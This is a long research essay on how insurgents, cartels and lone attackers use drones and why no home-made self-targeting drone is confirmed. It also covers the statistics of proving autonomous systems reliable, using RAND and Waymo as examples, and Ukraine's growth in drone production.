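Insurgents, drug cartels and lone attackers usually lack the state budget, factories and engineers that both armies in Ukraine can draw on, so they are a better test of what small teams do with purchased parts. Researchers have been forecasting for years what such people will build, and the record is now long enough to check those forecasts.

### Two forecasts

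Russell (2022), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that people could convert civilian camera drones into weapons that find their own targets. He noted that commercial drones could already fly around obstacles and lock onto a particular person. He wrote that once somebody had adapted that software for killing, it would inevitably spread around the world. He therefore thought governments could only hope to control the drones, not the software.

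Russell was more worried about large numbers of home-made autonomous weapons than about a few. He did not expect a few to be much worse than a few remotely piloted weapons, which armed groups already had. A small group has few pilots, so it can fly only a few piloted drones at once, but it can use as many autonomous drones as it can buy or build.

In July, Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, went further, arguing that mass-casualty drone attacks need almost no new technology and that the remaining barrier is integration, the work of combining existing abilities in one small machine. He accepts that most battlefield drones still need a human pilot because it is hard to tell friend from enemy, but says that an attacker who does not care whom he kills has a much easier problem. He expects such weapons to appeal mainly to rogue states, but thinks terrorist groups might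 also build or acquire them. He leaves open whether cheap swarms will be universally available in 5, 10 or 15 years.

Both forecasts are about step 4 of the autonomy scale, where the machine chooses its own target, while most of the record is about step 1.

### The Islamic State's programme

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that once held large parts of Iraq and Syria, built the best-documented drone programme of any armed group without a state sponsor. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) traces its purchases through court cases and the serial numbers of captured drones. The group bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, partly through businesses that two brothers from Bangladesh had set up in Britain, Spain and Bangladesh. It adapted commercial quadcopters to carry small munitions and also built its own fixed-wing aircraft.

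At its peak in spring 2017, the group carried out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month. By September, observers reported only seven sightings of its drones in a month. Military officials believe the bombs killed more than a dozen people in all and injured dozens more. Hambling, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy in 2025, judged that the drones caused alarm and delayed operations but did little serious damage, and that American jamming largely countered them.

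Rassler attributes the programme's growth to the group's territory and organisation as well as to cheap drones. Territory gave the group factories and room to work, and a central authority set standards for its weapons. Its drone crews filled in checklists before and after each flight, and planning started at least a year before the bombing campaign. The group therefore had the organisation that, under Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, matters most for a cheap weapon.

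The forms also recorded pilot training, which fits a programme that depended on remote control. The group is known to have come closest to more autonomy with ground vehicles. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, reports that its specialist factories experimented with autonomous car bombs, but does not say whether any of them worked.

### How far armed drones have spread

The broadest count comes from ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide. Its *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) found that 469 non-state armed groups had used drones in at least one attack in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025.

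Myanmar probably inflates the total, because its resistance to military rule is split among many groups that are counted separately. ACLED (2024) recorded more than 2,600 new armed actors there since April 2021 and put them at 21 percent of all active non-state armed groups worldwide. Those figures imply about 12,400 active groups in total, so the 469 would be less than 4 percent of them. The years don't match exactly, but most armed groups appear never to have attacked with a drone, even though almost anyone can buy one.

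There is less evidence about what Myanmar's groups have built. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a brief from Australia's Lowy Institute, reports that one group, the Chin National Army, has a dedicated unit that modifies commercial drones to resist jamming.

Researchers have counted attacks in Mexico more carefully. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) summarises the work of NCITE, a US government-funded counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska. NCITE found 221 incidents with armed drones between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 27 killed a total of 77 people, and the rest, about seven in eight, killed nobody. The cartels mostly use small commercial drones. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel has also used FPV drones and experimented with fibre-optic control.

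Nobody has established which group was behind 136 of the 221 incidents. Small Wars Journal separately reported that Mexican cartels account for about 13 percent of drone attacks by organisations on the US terrorism list, a figure based on all 221 incidents. Counting only the 85 with a named group would lower the share to about 5 percent. The 13 percent figure also fits badly with *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), which places more than 90 percent of non-state drone attacks in the Middle East and North Africa. Both estimates may be right, since they cover different sets of groups, but such counts are safer for following one country over time than for comparing countries.

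Colombia had the steepest rise in drone attacks. The Guardian reports that ACLED counted 38 there in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025. The two counts differ widely, but both rose about fourfold or more within a year. The attacks also spread from 12 municipalities to 41. The figures are not evidence that the drones became more autonomous.

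### What a state sponsor adds

The Houthis have gone much further than the Islamic State did, mainly because of Iran. Iran's Revolutionary Guards supplied designs, technical help and training, while the Houthis bought components on the world market, according to a 2025 Combating Terrorism Center article on drone terrorism. American intelligence estimated in 2024 that the main Iranian-supplied models could fly between 900 and 2,500 kilometres.

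Long range does not make a drone autonomous, however, because a drone can fly far by following stored positions, which is step 2. The Al Habtoor Research Centre writes that "emerging platforms" navigate by AI-enabled vision when satellite signals fail. Even if the Houthis have such drones, navigating by camera only establishes the drone's position, and a person can still have chosen the target before launch.

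Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in December 2024, had its own drone unit and workshops. It may also have had a sponsor. The Combating Terrorism Center article cites reports that Ukrainian intelligence sent it about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators.

| Group | Bought | Supplied by a state | Made or changed by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2014–2018 | Commercial drones and parts | Nothing known | Adapted quadcopters, own fixed-wing aircraft |
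| Houthis | Components on the world market | Iranian drones, designs and training | Long-range models with Iranian help |
| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham | Consumer drones, parts through covert networks | Reportedly Ukrainian drones and operators | Printed parts, own production |
| Mexican cartels | Small commercial drones | Nothing known | Adapted drones, fibre-optic trials |
| Chin National Army | Commercial drones | Nothing known | Better resistance to jamming |

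None of the studies behind these entries describes a drone that did more than fly between waypoints. Seldon's *New Research Compares How Terrorist Groups and Cartels Are Using Drones* summarises a comparison that found the same divide between sponsored and unsponsored groups. Iran-backed organisations have used military-grade drones in precision strikes, while terrorist groups without a sponsor, like the cartels, use commercial drones with improvised modifications.

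### Individuals and small cells

People acting alone have achieved much less than armed groups. Paterson and Khalil list plots going back to 2011, when American authorities arrested a man who planned to fly drones carrying explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. They stopped two more plots in 2024, one against a power station in Nashville and the other against the Phoenix Pride parade. The Phoenix suspect, a minor at the time, was sentenced to nearly two years, Fox 10 Phoenix reports. In late 2025, Belgian police uncovered a plot against the prime minister, and Australian police arrested seven people who had explosives and one armed drone.

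Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, adds cases from Türkiye, Indonesia and Kuwait and concludes that most such plots have come to nothing. Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Factors in Terrorist Use of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, found no recorded terrorist drone attack in the United States as of 2025. Elsewhere, Venezuelan military defectors launched armed drones at Venezuela's president in 2018, and Iraqi insurgents launched them at Iraq's prime minister in 2021. Both men survived, and neither attack was the work of a lone amateur.

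Lone attackers who have used drones successfully have usually done so to scout a target beforehand. The man who murdered worshippers in Christchurch in 2019 did this, as did one of the two men who tried to kill Donald Trump during the 2024 campaign. Scouting did not require either man to build or program anything.

The case of Mohamed Al Bared comes closest to the claim about small teams. Al Bared, a British doctoral student in engineering, built a prototype drone with a 3D printer and meant to send it to the Islamic State. His case fits Righetti and Boulanin's statement that any motivated individual could make a mobile weapon, but few people have his training, and police arrested him before he sent the drone. Court cases are also a biased sample, because they include only people who got caught and leave out those who gave up on building a drone or who built one but have not yet used it.

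### Know-how from the internet

Instructions can partly replace a sponsor. Costa's *How open knowledge in cyberspace fuels drone weaponization*, a chapter published in May 2026 by the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, examines online tutorials and maker communities, where hobbyists teach one another to build things. DIY Drones, which she calls the largest group of drone enthusiasts, has more than 80,000 members. Costa writes that most of these communities promote responsible uses, but few people oversee them. Videos about arming drones are on mainstream platforms, and young viewers praise them in the comments. She argues that games and military footage have made armed drones seem like ordinary consumer products.

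Costa shows that the material is easy to find and popular, but she does not estimate how many viewers build anything or how many attackers learned this way. Her opening example, an American teenager who posted videos of armed home-made drones and was later expelled from his university over alleged threats, involved no attack. Dass offers a more direct link, the case of a 14-year-old in Türkiye whom investigators found with training manuals on bomb-making and drones.

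Sangwan (2026), in *Modern Warfare*, explains that the Islamic State's supporters moved their teaching online after the group lost the territory where it had run workshops and camps. In late 2024, after its supporters had been publishing detailed manuals for months, the group still sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to the Lake Chad basin to teach its West African affiliate to use drones. Sending instructors that far is slow and risky, so its leaders presumably thought the manuals were not enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that tacit knowledge about nuclear weapons spreads mainly through personal contact. The same seems true of flying commercial drones, even though every part is for sale.

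### The search for a drone that picks its own targets

There is no well-documented case of an armed group or an individual building a drone that chose its own target and using it in an attack. Specialists still write about this as a future possibility. The Combating Terrorism Center article treats AI-assisted targeting as an emerging risk. C-UAS Hub, summarising a 2024 report by the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and the weapons-tracking organisation Conflict Armament Research, lists AI integration among governments' concerns and adds that governments had not widely reported even armed drones.

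The closest case Russell cited is the Kargu, a small attack drone that the Turkish company STM sells and advertises as capable of an "autonomous hit". According to the United Nations, non-state actors received Kargus and used them in Libya in 2020. But the drones were made in a factory, and STM's advertising doesn't prove that anyone used them autonomously. Turkey was also arming the government in Tripoli at the time, so the recipients were probably on a state's side.

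The other candidates all belong to states. One is a reported 2024 test of ten fully autonomous drones, which had an army's support. The Ukrainian drone maker that reported the test told New Scientist that people later flew piloted drones over the area to find out what had been hit, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Why there is no confirmed case

One explanation is that armed groups don't need autonomy yet. Russell's argument depends on groups running out of pilots, which has not obviously happened to any of them. Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, and there were no reports that any of them selected its own targets. To avoid jamming, groups have copied the use of fibre-optic control cables from Ukraine. Dass reports that several groups in the Sahel already use them, and the Jalisco cartel has tried them.

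Skill is another plausible barrier. Paterson and Khalil write that autonomous navigation with AI requires advanced coding, places to test and specialist knowledge, whereas 3D printing is much less demanding. RUSI's researchers think armed groups can make crude autonomous weapons but doubt they could gather the training images for more selective ones. AI coding assistants may since have reduced the programming skill required, but they do not provide a place to test.

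Reliability matters to a group whose own fighters are close to the enemy. False alarms persuaded Ukraine's armed forces to keep a person in charge. As Choussat points out, unreliability would not deter somebody who wants to kill indiscriminately, so it explains the insurgents' behaviour better than that of would-be mass murderers.

Policing explains why few lone attackers launch a drone, but not why their plans lacked autonomy, since the plotters police caught were not preparing self-targeting drones either. Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, in *The Logic of Terrorist Use of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, list other obstacles to drone attacks, including access to munitions, the skill to adapt a drone and the risk to its operator. They judge that conditions favouring such attacks are outpacing these obstacles.

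Finally, such a drone may have flown without anyone noticing. An autonomous drone may leave no operator logs or video behind, according to Small Wars Journal. Ukraine has laboratories that can read the computer in a captured drone, but in Mexico most attacks don't have a named culprit. The Ukrainian test of 2024 became public only two years later. However, armed groups usually advertise new weapons. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage argue in *The Islamic State Drone Program* that the Islamic State's innovation with drones was mainly in propaganda. A group like that would have had a strong reason to film a drone that found and attacked targets by itself.

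Lack of need and lack of skill together explain most of the record. Choussat's claim that ethics and the military's other priorities hold autonomous weapons back more than engineering does may be true of states, but ethical restraint cannot explain why the Islamic State never used one. Russell was right that armed drones would spread and that nobody could contain the software, but the home-made autonomous weapons he thought might come next have not appeared in four years.

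This record is a less reliable guide to the next few years, though. The Islamic State's programme collapsed before Nvidia began selling its $99 computer for running AI models, so the group never had the options available today. The Combating Terrorism Center article describes drone terrorism as long stable periods broken by short bursts of innovation, and predicts that the war in Ukraine will set off the next burst. Fibre-optic cable for controlling drones has already spread from that war to the Sahel.

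## What it takes to show that an autonomous system works

An armed group can learn most of what it needs to know about a drone from a handful of flights, but a company that wants to deliver parcels over a town needs thousands to show that its drone almost never crashes. This is why some argue that testing, not parts, is now the main barrier to autonomous systems. Mass production has made parts cheap, which lowers the cost of each crash, but the number of flights needed to show that failures are rare depends only on how rare they have to be.

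Autonomy makes testing harder as well. Kalra and Paddock point out in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, that engineers can test an airbag in a laboratory because they know the temperatures and impacts it will face. Nobody can list everything a self-driving car will meet, so its developers have to drive it on real roads. Software updates also weaken earlier evidence, because trials of the old version can't reveal faults that the new one introduced.

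### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with the same probability F on every trial, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − F)^n. After a long run without failures, a high value of F is hard to believe, because such a system would probably have failed by then. Statisticians usually draw the line where the chance of a clean run drops to 5 percent:

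(1 − F)^n = 0.05, which gives F ≈ 3/n

A builder who has seen no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 10 percent after 30 flights without a failure and about 1 percent after 300. Kalra and Paddock write the same formula in terms of success, as C = 1 − R^n, where C is the confidence and R is the chance of success on each trial. The table applies the formula to several standards.

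| Success rate the builder wants to show | Successes in a row needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2 |
| 50 percent | 5 |
| 90 percent | 29 |
| 99 percent | 299 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 |

Five successful flights in a row are enough to show that a system works more often than not. Showing that it works 999 times in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flights without a failure, or about 4,700 if one fails.

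The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the builder counts all of them. Five successful flights over an empty field on a calm day are no evidence of how the system performs in rain or under jamming. If the builder picked those five from thirty flights, they are also no evidence that the system succeeds more than half the time. Even the small numbers at the top of the table are therefore a best case.

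Still, testing holds builders back mainly to the extent that their systems have to be safe. Horowitz and Schwartz argued that users of cheap attack drones can accept a success rate of 10 or 20 percent, and two good flights are enough to establish that. Poor reliability still costs these users money, since they need more drones for each hit, but they can find faults during use. The delivery company can't, because its failures can hurt other people and a regulator can ground it until it has evidence of safety. The company therefore has to test partly to get permission, a requirement that does little to stop people who fly without it.

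### RAND's 275 million miles

Driving is an extreme case because human drivers rarely kill anyone on a given mile. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial and calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to go without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. Dividing 3 by the human death rate per mile gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

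That figure holds only if there are no deaths. By the same formula, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, instead of only showing that it is below the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safety takes longer to measure in safer cars because there are fewer crashes to count.

Injury rates are much easier to measure than death rates. People reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches that rate with about 4 million injury-free miles. Ten cars driving around the clock could cover that distance in under two years, but they would need about 125 years to show that they match the death rate.

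Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove a self-driving car safe before the public used it. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years.

### Waymo's record

The history of Waymo, which began as Google's project, shows what it takes to build up such evidence. The project started in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and reached San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) puts the total at 14 cities in September. The cars are Level 4, which means they do all the driving without human supervision,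 but only under certain conditions.

Waymo has raised about $27 billion, according to Sacra, an investor-research site. It raised $16 billion of this in February 2026, and Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, would supply $13 billion of that round. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) presents the $16 billion as paying for expansion to more cities, so it is a poor guide to the cost of proving that the cars are safe. The other $11 billion or so is a better guide, but it paid for developing the cars as well as testing them, and it probably leaves out much of what Google spent in the early years.

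Waymo reports on its safety page that it had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026). At that pace the fleet almost certainly passed RAND's figure of 275 million in July, seventeen years after the project began. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

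| Type of crash | Waymo | Average human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |

This is very strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. Waymo does not yet publish a separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. RAND's decade-old calculation still holds, even for the company with the most driverless miles.

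IIHS made its own comparison, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports, kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found that Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these than human drivers. Waymo also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as the company's own figure. It had 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

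Both comparisons have weaknesses. The human average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat. None of the cities in Waymo's figures gets much snow. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger, which leaves fewer people in the car to injure. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This is a good answer because empty seats could not explain a gap of that size.

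The comparisons also leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred its robotaxis from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said that three of the cars had driven into closed construction zones and that another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later Waymo issued two recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), though another report gave 3,871. Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. A system can be relied on only under the conditions in which its builders have tested it, and Waymo's 271 million miles of mostly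 city driving did not settle how its cars would behave at a freeway lane closure.

No small team using open software has a comparable record. Miles driven with openpilot don't count toward one, because a driver was always supervising. Other well-funded companies haven't published one either. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the others don't release their driverless mileage.

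### The people who help driverless cars

Waymo's cars still get help from people. When the software has low confidence about a situation, it sends a request to a remote assistance agent, who replies with advice that the software can reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

That ratio limits how much help the cars can get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and in the same month Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if every agent were always busy, that would be less than two minutes of help per ride. The true figure must be lower, since agents also wait for requests and deal with collisions, so people are clearly not driving the cars remotely.

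For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, how often their cars ask for remote help, and all seven refused to answer. The report also cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. Waymo's safety results therefore depend on both its cars and its remote agents, and a team that copied the software without the staff could not count on the same results.

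### Small computers, bad weather and deception

Drones have less power and less room for sensors than cars. Jake Steckler, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI and a former US Army aviation officer, interviewed American officials, drone makers and Ukrainian soldiers for *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, August 2026). Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. A team that relies on a free model's published score will therefore overestimate how well its drone recognises things. Models that can reason about a scene, for example to tell a wrecked tank from a working one, take far too long to run on such hardware.

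Larger computers and extra sensors would help, but they add weight and drain the battery. Camera navigation works badly in poor visibility and quickly changing surroundings. Expensive aircraft can carry several kinds of sensor to make up for this, but the small, expendable drones most common in Ukraine cannot. Steckler acknowledges that these limits are easing as small processors improve.

Deception is a different kind of problem because the opponent is trying to make the system fail. Steckler describes US Marines who tricked an AI camera by posing as trees or using cardboard boxes as cover. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys, smoke, and cloaks that hide body heat. The rule of 3/n assumes that the next trial will be like the previous ones, but an enemy tries to make it different. A drone that found its target in all 300 tests may fail on the first day that the enemy puts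 out decoys, so a military tester can never finish testing the way an airbag maker can.

More data would help with both weather and deception, but Steckler doubts that armed forces can collect enough. Waymo's latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, and no similar dataset exists for battlefields that an army has not yet seen. Fixing one fault can also cause another. When developers trained self-driving cars on crash data, the cars learned to swerve so hard that they crashed more often.

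### What armies require

American law requires the armed forces to test weapons "under realistic combat conditions" with typical users before relying on them. Steckler cites a RAND finding that testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. Most of the development budget therefore goes to other things, which is evidence against the claim that testing is the main barrier, at least financially. But these figures are for conventional weapons, and testing may well take a larger share for autonomous ones.

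Testing and approving an autonomous system can take much longer than building a prototype. The US Navy awarded Northrop Grumman a contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. It flew a year later, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019. Engineers were still developing the aircraft in those six years, so testing was only part of the delay. Accidents grounded the fleet in 2020, and the Navy decided in 2024 to retire it. Limiting tests is also risky. The Pentagon rushed out small Switchblade attack drones after limited initial testing, and they performed poorly against jamming in Ukraine.

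Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from between one and two years to as little as two weeks, and lets soldiers at the front do much of the testing. One soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Steckler thinks this works for cheap drones with a person in control, where a failure usually wastes one drone. It works much less well for systems that choose their own targets, because a mistake can kill the people who launched them. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, although software that might do some of their work was already on sale.

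In May 2025 the Pentagon moved to weaken its own testing by ordering cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff of its testing office and 80 percent to the office's budget. If testing is a barrier mostly because someone requires it, a government can lower that barrier with a memo, without making any system more reliable.

### Whether simulation can replace the road

Developers reply that they need not drive every mile, because most miles are uneventful and a simulator can skip them. If a dangerous situation comes up once in every 1,000 miles, for example, 275 million miles contain about 275,000 such situations, which a computer could run through quickly. In 2016 RAND suggested alternatives such as simulators, mathematical modelling, and tests of particular scenarios, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site.

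Waymo provides the best evidence for this reply. It relied on simulation and other checks to open its driverless service to the public long before it had driven enough miles to prove much, and the injury results since then have been good. It also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

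But a replay of human crashes cannot reveal the crashes that only a machine would cause, such as those that come from driving for a long time in a closed lane, which few people would do. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a fix can pass a developer's checks and still fail. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and said that the corrected version had reached the whole fleet by 17 November of that year. Yet The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the American road-safety regulator found that most of the reported incidents came after that date, and that in November 2026 it began to examine whether the fix had worked. The fleet has grown since the fix, so some increase in the count was likely, but Waymo assesses every release before using it and evidently missed something.

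Simulators have a similar weakness with drones. The Delft racing team, for example, found that its simulation predicted crashes poorly. A simulator can count only the failures its makers knew how to include, but the formula requires a count of all failures.

There is less evidence about tests written by AI. A model can write thousands of test cases for a few dollars, and these should catch many ordinary programming errors. That matters to people like Burke, who had AI write a drone's control station and never read the code. But passing a thousand tests invented by an AI doesn't show that the failure rate is below 3/1,000, because the tests aren't drawn from real use. Estimating a failure rate from test results requires knowing how often each situation occurs on real roads or in real weather.

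Waymo has that information because its cars have driven enough miles to collect it. A small team can build a working prototype sooner by downloading a simulator and using it to find faults. To show a regulator how often the system will fail, the team still has to collect its own data or persuade a company with a large fleet to share some.

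## What it takes to produce and keep adapting autonomous systems

Once a team has shown that its drone is dependable, it still has to make the drone in large numbers and change it whenever the enemy finds a way to stop it. Steckler reports that Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day, and most attack drones fly only once.

Ukraine is the best test of whether small teams can build a sustained capability, because its drone industry was tiny in early 2022 and now makes millions of drones a year. Nearly all of these drones are remotely controlled or use terminal guidance. A drone that picks its own targets would need the same things, plus a stronger computer and better software, so the demands described here are a minimum for autonomous systems.

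### Soldiers as designers

In the first months of the invasion, Ukrainian soldiers bought hobby drones themselves and had them sent to the front. They altered some, and volunteers with 3D printers altered others to the soldiers' specifications. *User Innovation in Military Drone Development* (Berthelsen and Hartmann, 2026) examines how much of Ukraine's progress with drones came from such soldiers and how much from manufacturers.

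They conclude that soldiers were central, above all in finding new uses for existing machines. Soldiers realised that camera drones made for filming weddings could scout enemy positions and that racing drones could act like small missiles. They also began ramming Russian reconnaissance drones with FPV drones. Brave1, a government programme that supports defence start-ups, began developing interceptor drones only after that. Manufacturers did most of the work on components such as cameras and batteries.

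Berthelsen and Hartmann argue that the soldiers could do this only because of three conditions, one of which was the skill they already had. Many of the inventors had been software developers, telecoms engineers or drone hobbyists, and an officer who commanded four drone teams in the south had a doctorate in data mining. Ukraine's software industry exported more than $5 billion a year before the invasion, and many of its workers then volunteered or were called up.

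Another factor was a permissive organisation. Ukrainian commanders encouraged experiments and accepted that units would end up with different equipment, whereas an earlier study that Hartmann co-wrote found that soldiers elsewhere often hide their inventions from their superiors. The army also concentrated its skilled people. Battalion workshops of ten to twelve specialists could often change a drone's radio frequency within hours, and the most successful units attracted better pilots and extra money.

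Finally, Ukraine had firms that could use the soldiers' ideas. Some were founded by soldiers or employed them, and others sent their engineers to the front. They also made things that a workshop could not, such as anti-jamming modules, and built standard drones cheaply for soldiers to modify.

To reach these conclusions, Berthelsen and Hartmann searched major Western news outlets for articles from January 2022 to July 2025 that mentioned both Ukraine and drones. They manually selected the ones about innovation, added official reports, think-tank studies and specialist blogs, and compared the patterns they found with existing theories of innovation.

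The study acknowledges that journalists saw mostly what the Ukrainian army let them see, and that failed inventions rarely make the news. It is therefore good evidence that soldiers' ideas mattered, but poor evidence of how often such ideas work. It also covers only Ukraine, so it can't prove that an army without one of the three conditions would have failed. The freedom to experiment also led soldiers to use faulty equipment in critical situations, and some died as a result.

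### From thousands of drones to millions

Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre, reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 and that more than 500 made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. That is a 900-fold increase, not the 900 percent Molloy gives.

Both figures in the comparison are uncertain. The Georgetown Security Studies Review attributes the count of seven firms to Ukraine's digital minister, but Martins, in *The successes and failures of the Ukrainian drone industry*, counts 50 to 60 companies by 2021 and about 100 in 2022. The smaller number may cover only some types of maker. The 4.5 million figure also looks too high for FPV drones alone. *Game of drones* (2025), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, gives the same number as a forecast for drones of all kinds, including a little over 2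 million FPV drones.

The yearly totals in the table come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The counts of FPV drones come from Just Security for 2022 and 2025, Berthelsen and Hartmann for 2024, and RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* ("Ukraine made 8–9 million FPV drones this year") for 2026.

| Year | Drones of all kinds | FPV drones only |
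|---|---|---|
| 2022 | no total available | 3,000–5,000 |
| 2023 | 800,000 | no total available |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 1.5 million |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | about 3 million |
| 2026 | 7 million planned | 8–9 million |

The last row looks contradictory because the plan came first and the estimate of FPV drones dates from late November. Other totals for 2026 are higher still. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that the president is aiming for 20 million. Officials often confuse production capacity with actual production. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) describes a press release that covered only one procurement agency, whose deliveries had grown to almost 3.7 times the previous year's. One agency's deliveries can grow faster than production if it takes over purchases from other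 buyers. The exact numbers are therefore doubtful, but production clearly went from thousands to millions in about two years.

Ukraine needs such numbers because most attack drones fail. Molloy reports that its forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, and the Kyiv School of Economics estimates that FPV drones struck 30,000 to 45,000 targets a month. If both figures are right, Ukraine used about four to seven drones per target. Just Security gives a price of $300 to $400 a drone, which works out to about $1,300 to $2,700 per target. Ukraine's drone forces claim an average of $850.

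Public money largely funded this growth. In July 2022 the government launched a programme called Army of Drones, which paid manufacturers to supply drones, repair them and train pilots, according to European Security & Defence (2026). In the early years, donations to volunteer groups covered shortfalls, and many people assembled drones in home workshops. By 2025 the state had set aside 775 billion hryvnias, about $18.5 billion, for drones made in Ukraine. Foreign governments helped sustain this spending, and Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026) attributes the rapid growth of Ukraine's arms industry largely to European funding.

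The home workshops show that assembling a simple drone is easy, but an army that buys from hundreds of small teams also needs an administration that can keep up with them. OSW reports that Ukraine's drone forces were using more than 250 models of varying quality. In December 2024 the government began requiring makers to certify their drones, which slowed deliveries to the front. Six months later it opened an online platform where brigades could order FPV drones directly from approved firms.

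### When hobby parts stopped being enough

In a November 2025 study, the Kyiv School of Economics reports that most Ukrainian drone makers in 2022 and 2023 still used flight controllers, radios, navigation modules and cameras that hobbyists could buy online. These parts let Ukraine build large numbers of drones quickly, before it had an industry that could design its own.

Russia then learned to jam the drones. OSW cites an estimate that jamming stopped up to 75 percent of the drones that both sides used in 2024. Most hobby radios used the same few frequencies, so a jammer covering them could stop drones from many makers. Military equipment did not solve the problem, because it too lost its effectiveness quickly or cost too much to use in large numbers. So in 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian firms began designing their own systems.

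| Function | 2022–2023 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | Hobby radios on a few frequencies | Radios that switch between many frequencies, satellite links |
| Navigation | Satellite positioning | Motion sensors, ground beacons, cameras that compare the view with stored maps |
| Autonomy | Automatic take-off, landing and set routes | Software that follows a chosen target, early trials of drones that coordinate |

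Engineers and volunteers could quickly adapt ELRS, an open-source radio-control system, to new frequencies because its design was public. With a closed product, they would have had to wait for the manufacturer to make the change. Open designs therefore remained useful, but only to people who could modify them.

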